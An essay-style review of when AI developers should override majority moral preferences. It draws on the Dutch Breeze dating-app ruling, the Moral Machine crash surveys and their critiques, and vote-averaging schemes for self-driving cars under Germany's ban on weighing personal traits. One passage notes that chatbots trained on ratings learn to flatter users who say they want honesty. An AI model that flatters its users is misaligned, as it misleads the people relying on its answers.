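# Correcting popular moral preferences in AI despite majority endorsement of them

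## What it means to correct a preference most users hold

AI developers often ask their users or the wider public how a system should treat people. Sometimes most respondents favour a rule that the developers consider discriminatory. Correcting such a preference means deciding not to act on it. The developers may make this decision themselves, or a court or regulator may make it for them. Disputes about such decisions have arisen over self-driving cars, health care, insurance, online platforms and chatbots.

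Suppose a dating site has 1,000 members, 800 from one ethnic group (A) and 200 from another (B). When the company surveys them, 600 say the site should rank members of group B lower in everybody's results. The designers think this would be plain discrimination. In *Justice After Identity*, an essay on whether language models can judge impartially, Neuman (2026) points out that popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just, but that people can accuse a system that resists a common prejudice of failing to represent human values.

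### Preferences, tastes and discrimination

The 600 members have expressed a moral preference, which is a view about how the site ought to treat people. A member who would rather not date anyone from group B has a taste, which concerns only what that member receives. A member can have this taste and still think the site should not demote anyone, or might lack it and support the rule simply out of dislike for group B. Majority endorsement means that more than half of those asked support a moral preference, so counting tastes does not establish it, even when most members share the same one.

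The law also separates the two. Breeze, a Dutch dating app with roughly 30,000 active users a month, is a real counterpart to the invented site. As de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) recount in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, the company suspected that its matching algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones, and took the matter to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. In September 2023, the Institute held that users may legally prefer dates of a certain ethnicity, but that a company may not discriminate in giving access to a service. It counted an app that works worse for dark-skinned users as giving them less access.

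Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability. By the test in PrivacyWeb's *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods, an algorithm discriminates directly when one of its variables, categories or selection tools refers explicitly to a protected group. The rule that the 600 members want would fail that test at once. Breeze's algorithm passed it, because it had no data on ethnicity and no access to photographs, and worked from profile texts and from the record of who had liked whom. The Institute found indirect discrimination instead: a rule neutral on its face that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. (US law has the related idea of disparate impact.)

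Neutral data can lead to the unequal result through a proxy, a permitted piece of data that carries information about a characteristic the system may not use. The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) gives an example in *Wat is nodig om discriminatie door algoritmes bij werving en selectie*, a factsheet for recruiters. Software that rejects every applicant with a gap in the CV disproportionately rejects women, since women more often interrupt their careers when they have children. On Breeze, likes could be a proxy for skin colour. If most users are light-skinned and most prefer their own group, a low number of likes partly reflects a user's skin colour.

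Nobody measured whether Breeze's algorithm disadvantages anyone. The company assumed that people often want dates of their own ethnicity and that its algorithm favours popular profiles, and the Institute accepted both assumptions. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the first is likely, based on American and European research, but say that only a statistical analysis of the app could establish a disadvantage. The Institute also did not decide whether Breeze had broken the law, because the company never tried to justify its algorithm. Breeze began looking into the issue after users complained in a survey of seeing too little ethnic diversity. The diversity they asked for conflicted with the preference the company inferred from all users' likes.

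Economists call the first a stated preference and the second a revealed one. Ma and Gajos (2022), in *Not Just a Preference*, set the two side by side on a simulated dating site. Their 1,907 volunteers judged invented profiles with computer-generated faces that outside raters had found about equally attractive. Afterwards 1,338 of the volunteers said that race had not been an important factor in their choices. Ma and Gajos then took those who had used an ordinary swiping screen and compared their answers to Black and White profiles that suited them equally well. In 25% of such pairs they chose only the White profile, in 15% only the Black one, and in the remaining 60% they treated the two alike. (The paper's average bias score is 0.043, where those shares would give about 0.10, so the direction of the tilt is surer than its size.)

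A majority said race did not matter, and it made no visible difference in most pairs. But a tendency to choose against Black profiles in the remaining pairs would still lower them in any ranking learned from choices, so a group can be disadvantaged even if no majority wanted that.

Some writers look beyond both kinds of evidence to what people would endorse after reflection. Neuman describes one version, John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts judgments about cases, general principles and background theories until they fit together. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper against aligning AI to aggregated preferences, apply a similar idea to flattery. People say they want honest AI, yet reward answers that agree with them, and developers already treat this flattery as a defect to remove. That correction is easy to justify because users say they want honesty.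 Correcting the rule about group B is harder to justify, because six hundred people asked for it outright and the designers cannot simply assume that reflection would change their minds.

### Whose majority

The 600 are 60% of the members, but they could also be 75% of group A and nobody from group B, in which case everyone who would bear the burden of the rule opposes it. Citizens who have never joined the site also have a say, through the law. Dutch citizens had, through their parliament, banned companies from discriminating in the services they offer long before anyone examined the likes on Breeze. The overlap between users, citizens and the people a system affects varies by case. People ranked lower on a dating site are themselves users, but a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car may never have bought one.

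Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, whether a public servant or an AI program should decide on benefit claims if the program worked some weeks faster but wrongly rejected more people. Answers ran from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Claimants were on average about six points less willing than non-claimants to accept the program. In a British study with roughly equal numbers of each group, the researchers paid people for correctly guessing the other group's answers. Claimants guessed about right, but non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by about four points.

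Gaps of that size would overturn only a narrow majority, and they are differences between averages, not votes. But when a representative sample has four non-claimants for every claimant, its average mostly reflects the views of people who do not depend on the decision, and who also misjudge those who do.

The people who bear the burden do not always object, though. Ma and Gajos cite an earlier study of gay men in which 97% of Asian, 90% of Latino and 88% of Black men stated a preference for White men. They attribute the pattern to an existing racial hierarchy rather than a coincidence of personal tastes. A man who prefers White partners may still resent an app that ranks him lower, but a designer who polls the disadvantaged group to settle the matter may find that many of its members share the preference.

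### How popular preferences get into a system

Surveys are the most visible route. In a method called conjoint analysis, researchers show people pairs of options that differ in several features and estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people pick an option. Dong and colleagues did this with 800 Americans, each of whom chose between two welfare programs thirty times. Among those answering for themselves, one percentage point more speed raised a program's chance of being picked by about 0.2 points, and one point more in false rejections lowered it by 1.1. Dividing the first effect by the second implies that people would accept roughly 0.2 points of extra false rejections for each point of speed. The Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, produced the same general kind of weights for the characteristics of possible victims.

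A designer can copy such weights into a scoring formula. Suppose the dating site's survey implied that being in group B lowers a profile's score by ten points and a shared hobby raises it by five. A member of group B would then need two more shared hobbies than a member of group A to get the same score. The weights depend heavily on the survey's wording. A forced-choice question makes people pick one side, with no option to treat both equally, so it yields a weight even from respondents who would have preferred no ranking.

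Chatbots learn preferences from human ratings. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those marks, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second model. A mark doesn't record why the rater chose an answer, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they personally liked it or thought it good for the public, so the difference between taste and moral preference is lost before the ratings are aggregated. Raters comparing pages of dating profiles could teach a model to demote group B without any of them stating a rule.

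Open-ended questions give different results. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People may hold values they didn't mention, so these figures don't rule out majority support for those values. But they do suggest that many of the majorities designers cite appear only when a question asks about a specific value.

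In the last route, ranking systems learn from clicks, likes and purchases without asking users anything. This behaviour can differ from what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Learning from behaviour also lets a company distance itself from its users' prejudices. Rosenblat, Levy and colleagues (2016), in *Discriminating Tastes*, observed that Uber, by relying on passengers' ratings of drivers, could cater to racist customers without itself considering race.

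A ranking can also amplify the preference it picks up. Suppose members of the dating site like 50% of the group A profiles they see and 40% of the group B profiles. If the site shows profiles in proportion to their likes, the average B profile gets four showings for every five that the average A profile gets. If the site instead fills each member's ten daily places with the profiles most likely to be liked, and nothing else distinguishes the profiles, group B almost disappears, because there are always ten A profiles with slightly better odds. The Institute held that users may have their preferences but that Breeze may not amplify them. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the decision leaves unclear whether an app may reproduce those preferences in proportion.

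### Five ways to respond

If the site complied, it would apply the rule on behalf of all 1,000 members, including the 400 who did not ask for it. It would also be discriminating directly, which the Institute's factsheet describes as almost never lawful.

It could leave the choice to each user by offering a filter. This treats the moral preference as a taste again, and members who don't want the rule can ignore it. Group B is only partly helped, because if all 600 switch the filter on, none of them will see any B members. Jevan Hutson told Lefkowitz (2018), who reported on his research for Cornell University, that "serendipity is lost when people are able to filter other people out." Grindr, a dating app for gay men, offered a race filter for years and pledged to remove it only after months of Black Lives Matter protests.

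The obvious technical answer is to remove the characteristic. In *Detecting and Mitigating Discrimination in Online Platforms*, Luca and Svirsky recommend that marketplaces withhold details such as race and gender until the parties have agreed a transaction. This suits room rentals better than dating. Ma and Gajos tested a milder version, placing the name and photograph after the rest of the profile, and the average bias score fell from 0.043 to 0.012, an effect they call very small. Breeze's algorithm shows the limit of this approach, because it had no ethnicity data to remove.

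A site can also cap the influence of the preference. The strict form gives both groups equal exposure on average. To check this, however, a company needs to know who belongs to which group, and European data protection law in principle forbids processing data on ethnicity. Users can consent, but those who do may not resemble those who refuse. *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (2024), an earlier draft by the same two authors, describes a cap that works without such data by making every recommendation mutual. A member who sees ten profiles then appears to those same ten people and no one else, however popular that member is. The places this frees may not go to the members the algorithm used to pass over. The Institute saw no favouritism in adjustments of this kind, because they give disadvantaged users a more equal position, not a privileged one.

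Finally, the company can try to persuade its users. Grindr has run a campaign on equality, and other apps have written guidelines against racism. *Debiasing Desire* (Hutson, Taft and colleagues, 2018) argues more broadly that dating app design can change patterns of contact without overriding anyone's decisions. Persuasion respects the 600 members most, but group B's situation doesn't change until the persuasion works.

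Choosing among the five means answering three questions, and the answers differ considerably between, for example, a dating site and an insurer. The first is whether people really hold the preference or whether a forced choice or a screen layout produced it. The second is who may overrule it. Breeze asked a body whose decisions are only advisory, and philosophers disagree about which preferences should be counted at all. The third is what harm overruling it does, and to whom. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius expect that users of a corrected dating app might wait longer for a match and that some would leave, which hurts both the company and the members of group B who stay, since they have fewer people to meet.

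## Self-driving cars: do most people want some lives to count for more?

The best-known evidence that people want a machine to put some lives before others comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016 by a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked what the car should do when somebody was bound to die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that 2.3 million people had made 39.61 million decisions by December 2017. On average, they chose to spare the young over the old, executives over homeless people, athletes over large people and women over men.

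A carmaker that programmed these averages into a car would be discriminating directly by age and sex, which a German government commission had said in 2017 should be prohibited. But visitors to the site could not say that the car should ignore such characteristics. Later surveys offered that answer, and most people chose it for sex, fitness and social status, but the results for age conflict.

### The task and the people who did it

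In each scenario, the car killed one group if it stayed in its lane and another if it swerved. Each group had between one and five members, drawn from twenty characters that included a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that they left out solutions such as slowing down and stopping safely because they wanted people to face a hard choice with no fully satisfying answer.

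Each session had thirteen scenarios. Twelve tested age, sex, fitness, social status, the number of victims and species (humans or pets), with two scenarios for each factor, and one was entirely random. In every scenario the site also varied three other factors, making nine in all: which group the car would hit if it did nothing, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

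Anyone could take part, and the participants were not representative of any country. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The researchers reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education. The order of the effects stayed the same, apart from the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. But reweighting only works if participants think like non-participants in the same demographic group, for example if the older women who played the game think like those who didn't.

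On average, users were less willing to spare old people, homeless people, large people and men. When Awad and colleagues divided users by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, they found that every subgroup leaned the same way on every factor. Even men tended to spare women, and older users tended to spare the young. This suggests that the majority was not putting the whole burden on other people, but the evidence is limited. The "older" users were the oldest quarter of a young sample, so many of them must have been far from old age, and the questionnaire did not ask about homelessness or body size.

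### What an effect of 0.49 means

A group of children in one of these scenarios might also be crossing against the light or standing directly in the car's path. To separate the effect of age from these other circumstances, the researchers used conjoint analysis, the same method as in the welfare survey by Dong and colleagues. The site assigned the other circumstances at random, so younger and older groups faced them about equally often, and their effects cancel out over millions of scenarios. The age scenarios also matched the two sides in number and sex, with each boy facing a man or an elderly man. The researchers then calculated the difference between how often users spared the younger side and how often they spared the older side.

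For age, the difference is 0.49. Exactly one side survives each time, so the two rates add up to 1, which means users spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time and the older side about 25.5%. The weakest of the nine effects is a preference for leaving the car in its lane, at 0.06. Users spared the side favored by staying in lane 53% of the time and the other side 47%. Awad and colleagues plot the effects of status, fitness and sex without printing exact values. All three are between 0.06 and 0.49, with status the largest and sex the smallest. Country averages range from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 for status and from roughly zero to 0.3 for sparing women.

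The status figure compares only executives with homeless people. In the supplement to their paper, Awad and colleagues say they left out the doctors, pregnant women and criminals who also appeared in the status scenarios.

The figure of 0.49 is an average over decisions, so it does not show that three quarters of people want cars to spare the young. Suppose 49% of users always save the younger side, while the other 51% ignore age and so save the younger side half the time. The younger side then survives in 74.5% of cases (49% plus 25.5%), which matches the observed rate, although fewer than half of the users prefer to save the young. The rate would be the same if every user favoured the young but let some other factor decide about half the time.

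Smaller effects are even weaker evidence of what most users prefer. An effect of 0.2 could come from a fifth of users who care a great deal and four fifths who don't care at all. So the Moral Machine's averages alone do not show that a majority endorses any preference, despite the large sample.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 users each on the site by how similar their nine effects were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster is mostly Latin America, together with France and some territories it once governed.

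Users' preference for sparing the young and people of high status was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and much stronger in the Southern cluster. Southern users were also unusually likely to spare women and fit people. Most countries lean in the same direction on each factor, so these are differences of degree.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, a 2026 paper on testing robots against local moral views, reproduces four countries' scores on a scale from 0 (the country with the weakest preference) to 1 (the country with the strongest). For sparing the young, China scores 0.10, Japan 0.28, the United States 0.63 and Mexico 0.68. China's score means that Chinese users' preference was close to the weakest found in any country, not that they were indifferent to age. The four countries' scores for status are closer together, between 0.37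 and 0.63.

Some of the variation correlates with social conditions. Users in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to status, and users in countries where women do relatively well in health and survival were more willing to spare women. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may influence people's moral views, or that egalitarian norms may shape both a country's economy and its users' answers. If the first explanation is right, a carmaker that followed local opinion would give homeless people the least protection in the countries where they are already worst off relative to everyone else.

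### Offering equal treatment as an answer

Bigman and Gray, two psychologists at the University of North Carolina, suspected that the question's format created much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They tested this in three studies run in 2019 and reported the results in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020).

For the first study they recruited about 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, aiming for samples that matched each country in age, sex and ethnicity, though Americans over 58 remained somewhat under-represented. After they removed 647 people who failed attention checks, 2,352 remained. They dropped the elaborate scenarios and asked directly how self-driving cars should be programmed, with one question for each factor except species. A random half of the participants had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing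 women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

Among people who had to choose a side, 87.7% saved women, while 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. People were assigned to the two versions at random, so both groups should have held similar views, and the difference comes from the answers on offer. When equal treatment was an option, it was the most common answer for every factor except the number of victims.

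An 88% majority can coexist with near-unanimous support for ignoring sex because a forced choice shows which way people lean but not how strongly. Someone who thinks women's lives matter more will choose women, and so will someone who thinks sex is irrelevant but feels a faint pull towards the older convention of saving women first. In the Moral Machine, where users could decide by the traffic light or the number of victims instead, sex had one of the weaker effects. Bigman and Gray's question gave people nothing else to decide by, which is probably why a faint leaning produced such a lopsided vote.

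Bigman and Gray anticipated the objection that people liked the third answer because it was the only one that did not mention killing. In their second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel, they reworded that answer to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the characteristic in question. Large majorities still chose it for sex, fitness and status, but for lawfulness, 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who were obeying the law. This suggests that participants rejected equal treatment when they thought a difference mattered, rather than simply picking whichever answer sounded fairest.

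In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. This is good evidence that people dislike the whole set of personal distinctions that the Moral Machine averages would imply, but little evidence of what they think about any one of them. This question was also a forced choice, so a participant who wanted to give children priority, but was appalled by the idea of giving it to executives, had to accept both or neither.

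Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had included race. Millions of forced choices between Black and White pedestrians might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars. They argue for the same caution about the characteristics the site did include.

### The wording objection and the sliders

The Moral Machine team responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad and colleagues, 2020). They accept that their users could not explicitly ask for equal treatment, but point out that anyone who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided each scenario on other grounds. If millions of people had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. This is a fair point about age, which had a large effect, but it is weaker for characteristics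 with small effects, because a minority could have produced those effects while everyone else ignored the characteristic.

Their main objection concerns wording. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds attractive, but one could describe the same policy as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people. Wording affected the answers in Bigman and Gray's own second study, which used phrasing somewhere between these two. For half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Some of that drop may be due to the participants rather than the wording, since the first study used samples designed to match the population and the second used whoever signed up on a paid-work website.

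The reply also reports previously unpublished data. After thirteen scenarios, users could agree to answer further questions, including a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a user who wanted to treat them equally could leave it in the middle. The page did not describe the middle position in words, so wording could not make equal treatment sound better or worse. The team analysed 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

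The middle was the most common slider position on sex and fitness, but not on age, where answers leaned clearly towards saving the young. Status was the only factor on which users' slider answers contradicted their choices in the scenarios. They had favoured executives over homeless people when they had to choose, but when they could state their view directly, the most common answer was to treat people of high and low status equally. Awad and colleagues conclude that the original choices may reflect an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

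Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier forced choices, so anyone who left it alone was counted as confirming those choices. The team looked separately at people who had moved the relevant slider and found the same pattern, but the starting position may still have influenced where they stopped. This makes the result on age somewhat less convincing and the result on status more convincing, because users had to move away from their own earlier answers on status to reach the middle.

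It is also unclear what the users thought they were reporting. In 2018 Awad and colleagues wrote that the sliders let users say how important each factor had been in their decisions. In the reply they write that the sliders let users say how important each factor should be. A user who had saved the children in every scenario might put the slider near the baby to describe those choices, without meaning that cars should follow the same rule. The reply also gives the most common slider position, which more than half of users may not have chosen.

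### Choosing what the car does instead

A programmer can't work out from "treat them equally" what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) address this difficulty in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics don't influence the decision. Impartiality rules out certain reasons but doesn't settle the decision, so the car needs a further rule.

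They consider several impartial rules. A car could choose its victim at random, which gives a man and a woman the same chance of survival. It could always stay in its lane, which is just as impartial but is certain to kill whoever is in front. It could also alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. Sometimes a car would need two rules at once. Suppose it is about to hit a mother and her child, and can save one of them by swerving left or the other by swerving right. Staying in the lane kills both. Under a rule to save as many lives as possible, the car has to swerve, but either direction saves one life, so it would have to choose between them at random.

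To see whether support for impartiality survives this kind of detail, they asked 102 people in November 2023 about three pairs of victims: a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each participant judged every pair three times, each time with a different impartial option as the third answer: staying in the lane, choosing at random or alternating. Participants chose staying in the lane 76% of the time, random choice 67% and alternation 61%.

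The following table sets their results beside those of Bigman and Gray's second study and the sliders.

| Characteristic | Chose to ignore it (843 Americans, 2019) | Most common slider position | Chose an impartial rule (102 people, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | Equal | 89.5% |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Equal | Not asked |
| Social status | 84.7% | Equal | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | Save the young | 41.2% |

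### Which majorities remain

All three methods agree on sex and status, and the two that covered fitness agree on that, although the methods use different wording and different kinds of participants. The majority for saving women and the apparent preference for executives both disappear once people can say that sex or status shouldn't matter. A designer whose car ignores these characteristics is therefore not overruling the car's users. No correction is needed, in the sense used for the dating site, because the moral preference that seemed to require one was largely a product of how the question was asked.

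Asking people directly what a car should do comes closer to measuring their moral preference than forced choices do. One could object that people say they want equality because it is the respectable answer, and that the forced choices reveal their real views. Some of them may be biased, but a person can have a bias and still sincerely want a car not to act on it. There is more reason to doubt that people want equality in every region. Bigman and Gray surveyed only Britain and the United States, and the sliders combine users from all over the world, so neither source establishes what people want in the Southern cluster, where the forced-choice preferences for women and for fit people were strongest.

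Support for ignoring age is weaker than support for ignoring sex or status in every comparison in the table, and it falls as the consequences become more explicit. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77.3% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, but only 61.1% did when the answer mentioned killing. When Paulo and colleagues specified what the car would do instead, 41.2% wanted equal treatment and 58.8% wanted to save the child. This is weak evidence that a majority would save the child, because with only 102 participants the 58.8% could be off by up to about ten points in either direction. Paulo and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison between the studies isn't clean, because the answers differed in more than one way.

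The preference for the young also appears in other research. *Valuing different human lives*, a set of studies on how people rank potential victims, found that age had a large and systematic effect on whom people chose to save. People saw lives as more equal when the issue was the right not to be killed than when it was the right to be rescued. A car crash in which saving one person means killing another raises both issues, which may partly explain why small changes in wording change people's answers so much. *Who would you save?* put forced choices to 253 children aged five to ten and to their mothers. The older children gave more priority to younger victims than the younger children did, which the researchers think reflects a growing understanding that old people have less time left to live.

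People can state and defend that reason, which is hard to say of the preference for executives. A designer who decides to ignore age therefore can't assume that the public secretly agrees. A large minority of people, and quite possibly a majority, want the car to save the child even when they can choose equal treatment instead. Age is the only one of the four personal characteristics for which refusing to act on the preference might fully count as correcting a popular moral preference.

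Researchers still use the forced-choice averages as a standard for AI. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents language models with 10,000 crash scenarios, calculates the weight each model gives to the nine factors, and measures how far these weights are from the human averages of 2018. On this measure, a model that ignores sex, as more than nine in ten of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted, would count as further from human preferences than an otherwise identical model that favours women as much as the website's users did.

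## Self-driving cars: averaging the public's votes or banning personal characteristics

The Moral Machine team studied how people judge crashes, but a car does not have to follow those judgments. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that would follow them, choosing whom a car hits by averaging the views of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine site. A 2021 German law instead forbids driverless vehicles from weighing people's lives by personal characteristics, whatever the public prefers.

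Averaging votes can turn a small group's leaning into a rule for every car, and it tends to give minorities less than their share of influence. The German ban prevents both problems for characteristics such as age and sex. But it doesn't settle whether a car should save the larger group, the preference with the firmest support in surveys.

### How the voting system works

Noothigattu and colleagues describe each possible outcome of a crash with 23 numbers. Twenty count the victims of each type, such as boys, female doctors or dogs, and another gives the total. The other two record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter has a weight for each number. A voter's score for an outcome is the sum of the 23 numbers, each multiplied by its weight.

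If x stands for the numbers and β for the weights, the score is β · x. People don't choose with perfect consistency, so the model gives only a probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z:

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference in score of 0 into a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 into about 84%. For each voter, the program finds the weights that make that voter's actual choices most probable. It then averages the weights of all N voters, and the car picks the outcome with the highest average score:

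β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

choose the x with the highest β̄ · x

The averaging has to happen in advance, because a car about to crash cannot run a million separate models in time. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the public's votes average to −1.4 for each child killed and −0.6 for each elderly person killed. A car using these weights would kill two elderly people (−1.2) rather than one child (−1.4). If every person had the same weight, it would kill the child.

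To test whether averaging loses much information, Noothigattu and colleagues compared it with a simulated election among the voters' individual models. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two possible outcomes and 95.1% with ten. But both methods use the same individual weights, so their agreement is not evidence that the weights describe people correctly. The site supplied only about 14 choices per voter. In a simulation with only ten weights per voter, 30 choices per voter were enough to find the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 choices were enough 92.4% of the time. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across so many voters. Random mistakes may plausibly cancel out, but a leaning that the forced choice produces in most people would remain after averaging.

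Averaging can also override a majority's wish for equal treatment. A voter who thinks sex is irrelevant gives it a weight of zero. Suppose 90% of voters do this, and the other 10% would spare women, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.1, which is too small to matter when the two sides differ in other ways. But when a car must hit either a man or a woman and everything else is equal, that weight makes it hit the man every time, even though 90% of voters wanted it to ignore sex.

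Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. They meant the votes as a last resort, for when the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't resolve it, and they wanted later versions to include ethical and legal principles. A programmer could combine the two approaches by giving all the human characters the same weight and letting the votes settle only the other questions, such as whether pedestrians come before passengers.

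### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how often a minority would get its way under this system. Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. One can picture each group's weights as an arrow. Only its direction matters, because doubling all the weights never changes which outcome scores higher.

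The angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of cases the groups disagree on is the angle divided by 180 degrees. They then disagree on half of all cases at 90 degrees and five sixths at 150 degrees.

The averaged arrow lies somewhere between the two. The minority wins this share of the disputed cases:

(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority)

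If a 30% minority has an arrow 90 degrees from the majority's, the majority can be placed at (1, 0) and the minority at (0, 1). The average is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3), which points 23.2 degrees away from the majority. Since 23.2 / 90 is 25.8%, the minority wins about 26% of the disputed cases, somewhat less than its 30% share of the population.

At 150 degrees, the minority's arrow is (−0.87, 0.5) and the average is about (0.44, 0.15). The average points only 18.8 degrees away from the majority's arrow, which is 12.5% of the 150 degrees. The minority's influence has halved because its arrow now points mostly opposite to the majority's, which shortens the average but hardly turns it.

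Even so, the minority does better than it would if people voted separately on each crash, since the 70% majority would then win every dispute. Real groups' preferences may also be closer together than in these examples, because the Moral Machine's subgroups all leaned the same way. When two groups' preferences are 60 degrees apart, the formula predicts that a 30% minority will win 28% of the disputed cases, which is close to proportional.

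The model makes every arrow the same length, but in the original system, people who choose more consistently get larger weights and so have more influence on the average. A small group whose members choose consistently could therefore win more than its share, while a less consistent group could win less.

### When voters exaggerate

These figures assume that people answer honestly. If they knew that cars would follow the average, they might exaggerate to pull it their way. At 90 degrees, the majority can report an arrow tilted 25.4 degrees away from the minority's side. The sideways part of its contribution is then 0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3, which cancels the minority's 0.3. The average now matches the majority's true preference, and the minority's share of disputed cases falls from 26% to zero. The minority can't counter this by exaggerating too, because its honest answer already pulls the average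 toward its side as strongly as any answer could.

Feffer and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Whenever the groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answer (a Nash equilibrium), the majority wins every disputed case. Such a point exists if the arrows are less than about 155 degrees apart with a 30% minority, or about 125 degrees with a 45% minority. Beyond these limits, one group can always gain by changing its answer, so the result never settles.

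The proof treats each group as a single player that reports its weights directly. Feffer and colleagues argue, more informally, that members wouldn't need to coordinate if each knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, since no manufacturer had promised to follow their answers. The danger would arise once a manufacturer made that promise, particularly if organised groups then told their supporters how to answer.

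A carmaker could also combine the votes by taking the median of each weight instead of the mean. In the two-group model, this removes the incentive to exaggerate. But the median voter always belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone votes honestly.

Another method, randomised dictatorship, picks one voter at random and follows that person's weights. Voters gain nothing by lying about their weights, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of deciding. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. If a manufacturer drew one voter for its whole fleet, every car might follow someone who would always hit the homeless person.

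Feffer and colleagues also recommend discussion alongside voting, so that people with conflicting values can try to reach agreement. Discussion might change some minds, but the programmer would still need a rule for handling any remaining disagreement.

All of these methods determine how much influence each voter has. A preference for sacrificing homeless people still gets its share of that influence unless someone decides beforehand that the car may not consider whether a person is homeless.

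### Germany's ban on personal characteristics

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. They consulted experts and test-drove experimental cars, but they mention no survey of the public in their account of their work. They finished more than a year before Awad and colleagues published the Moral Machine results, so they were not responding to the majority preferences reported there.

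Rule 9 in the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving's *Report* (2017) strictly prohibits distinctions based on "personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the rule, people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't.

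The reasoning starts from human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution protects. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the Aviation Security Act, which concerned shooting down hijacked planes. It held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The Ethics Commission acknowledges that this position is controversial among lawyers and ethicists, but says lawmakers should observe it. Human dignity also supports a ban on using age and sex, since if everyone has the same dignity, a car cannot treat a person's life as worth less because they are old.

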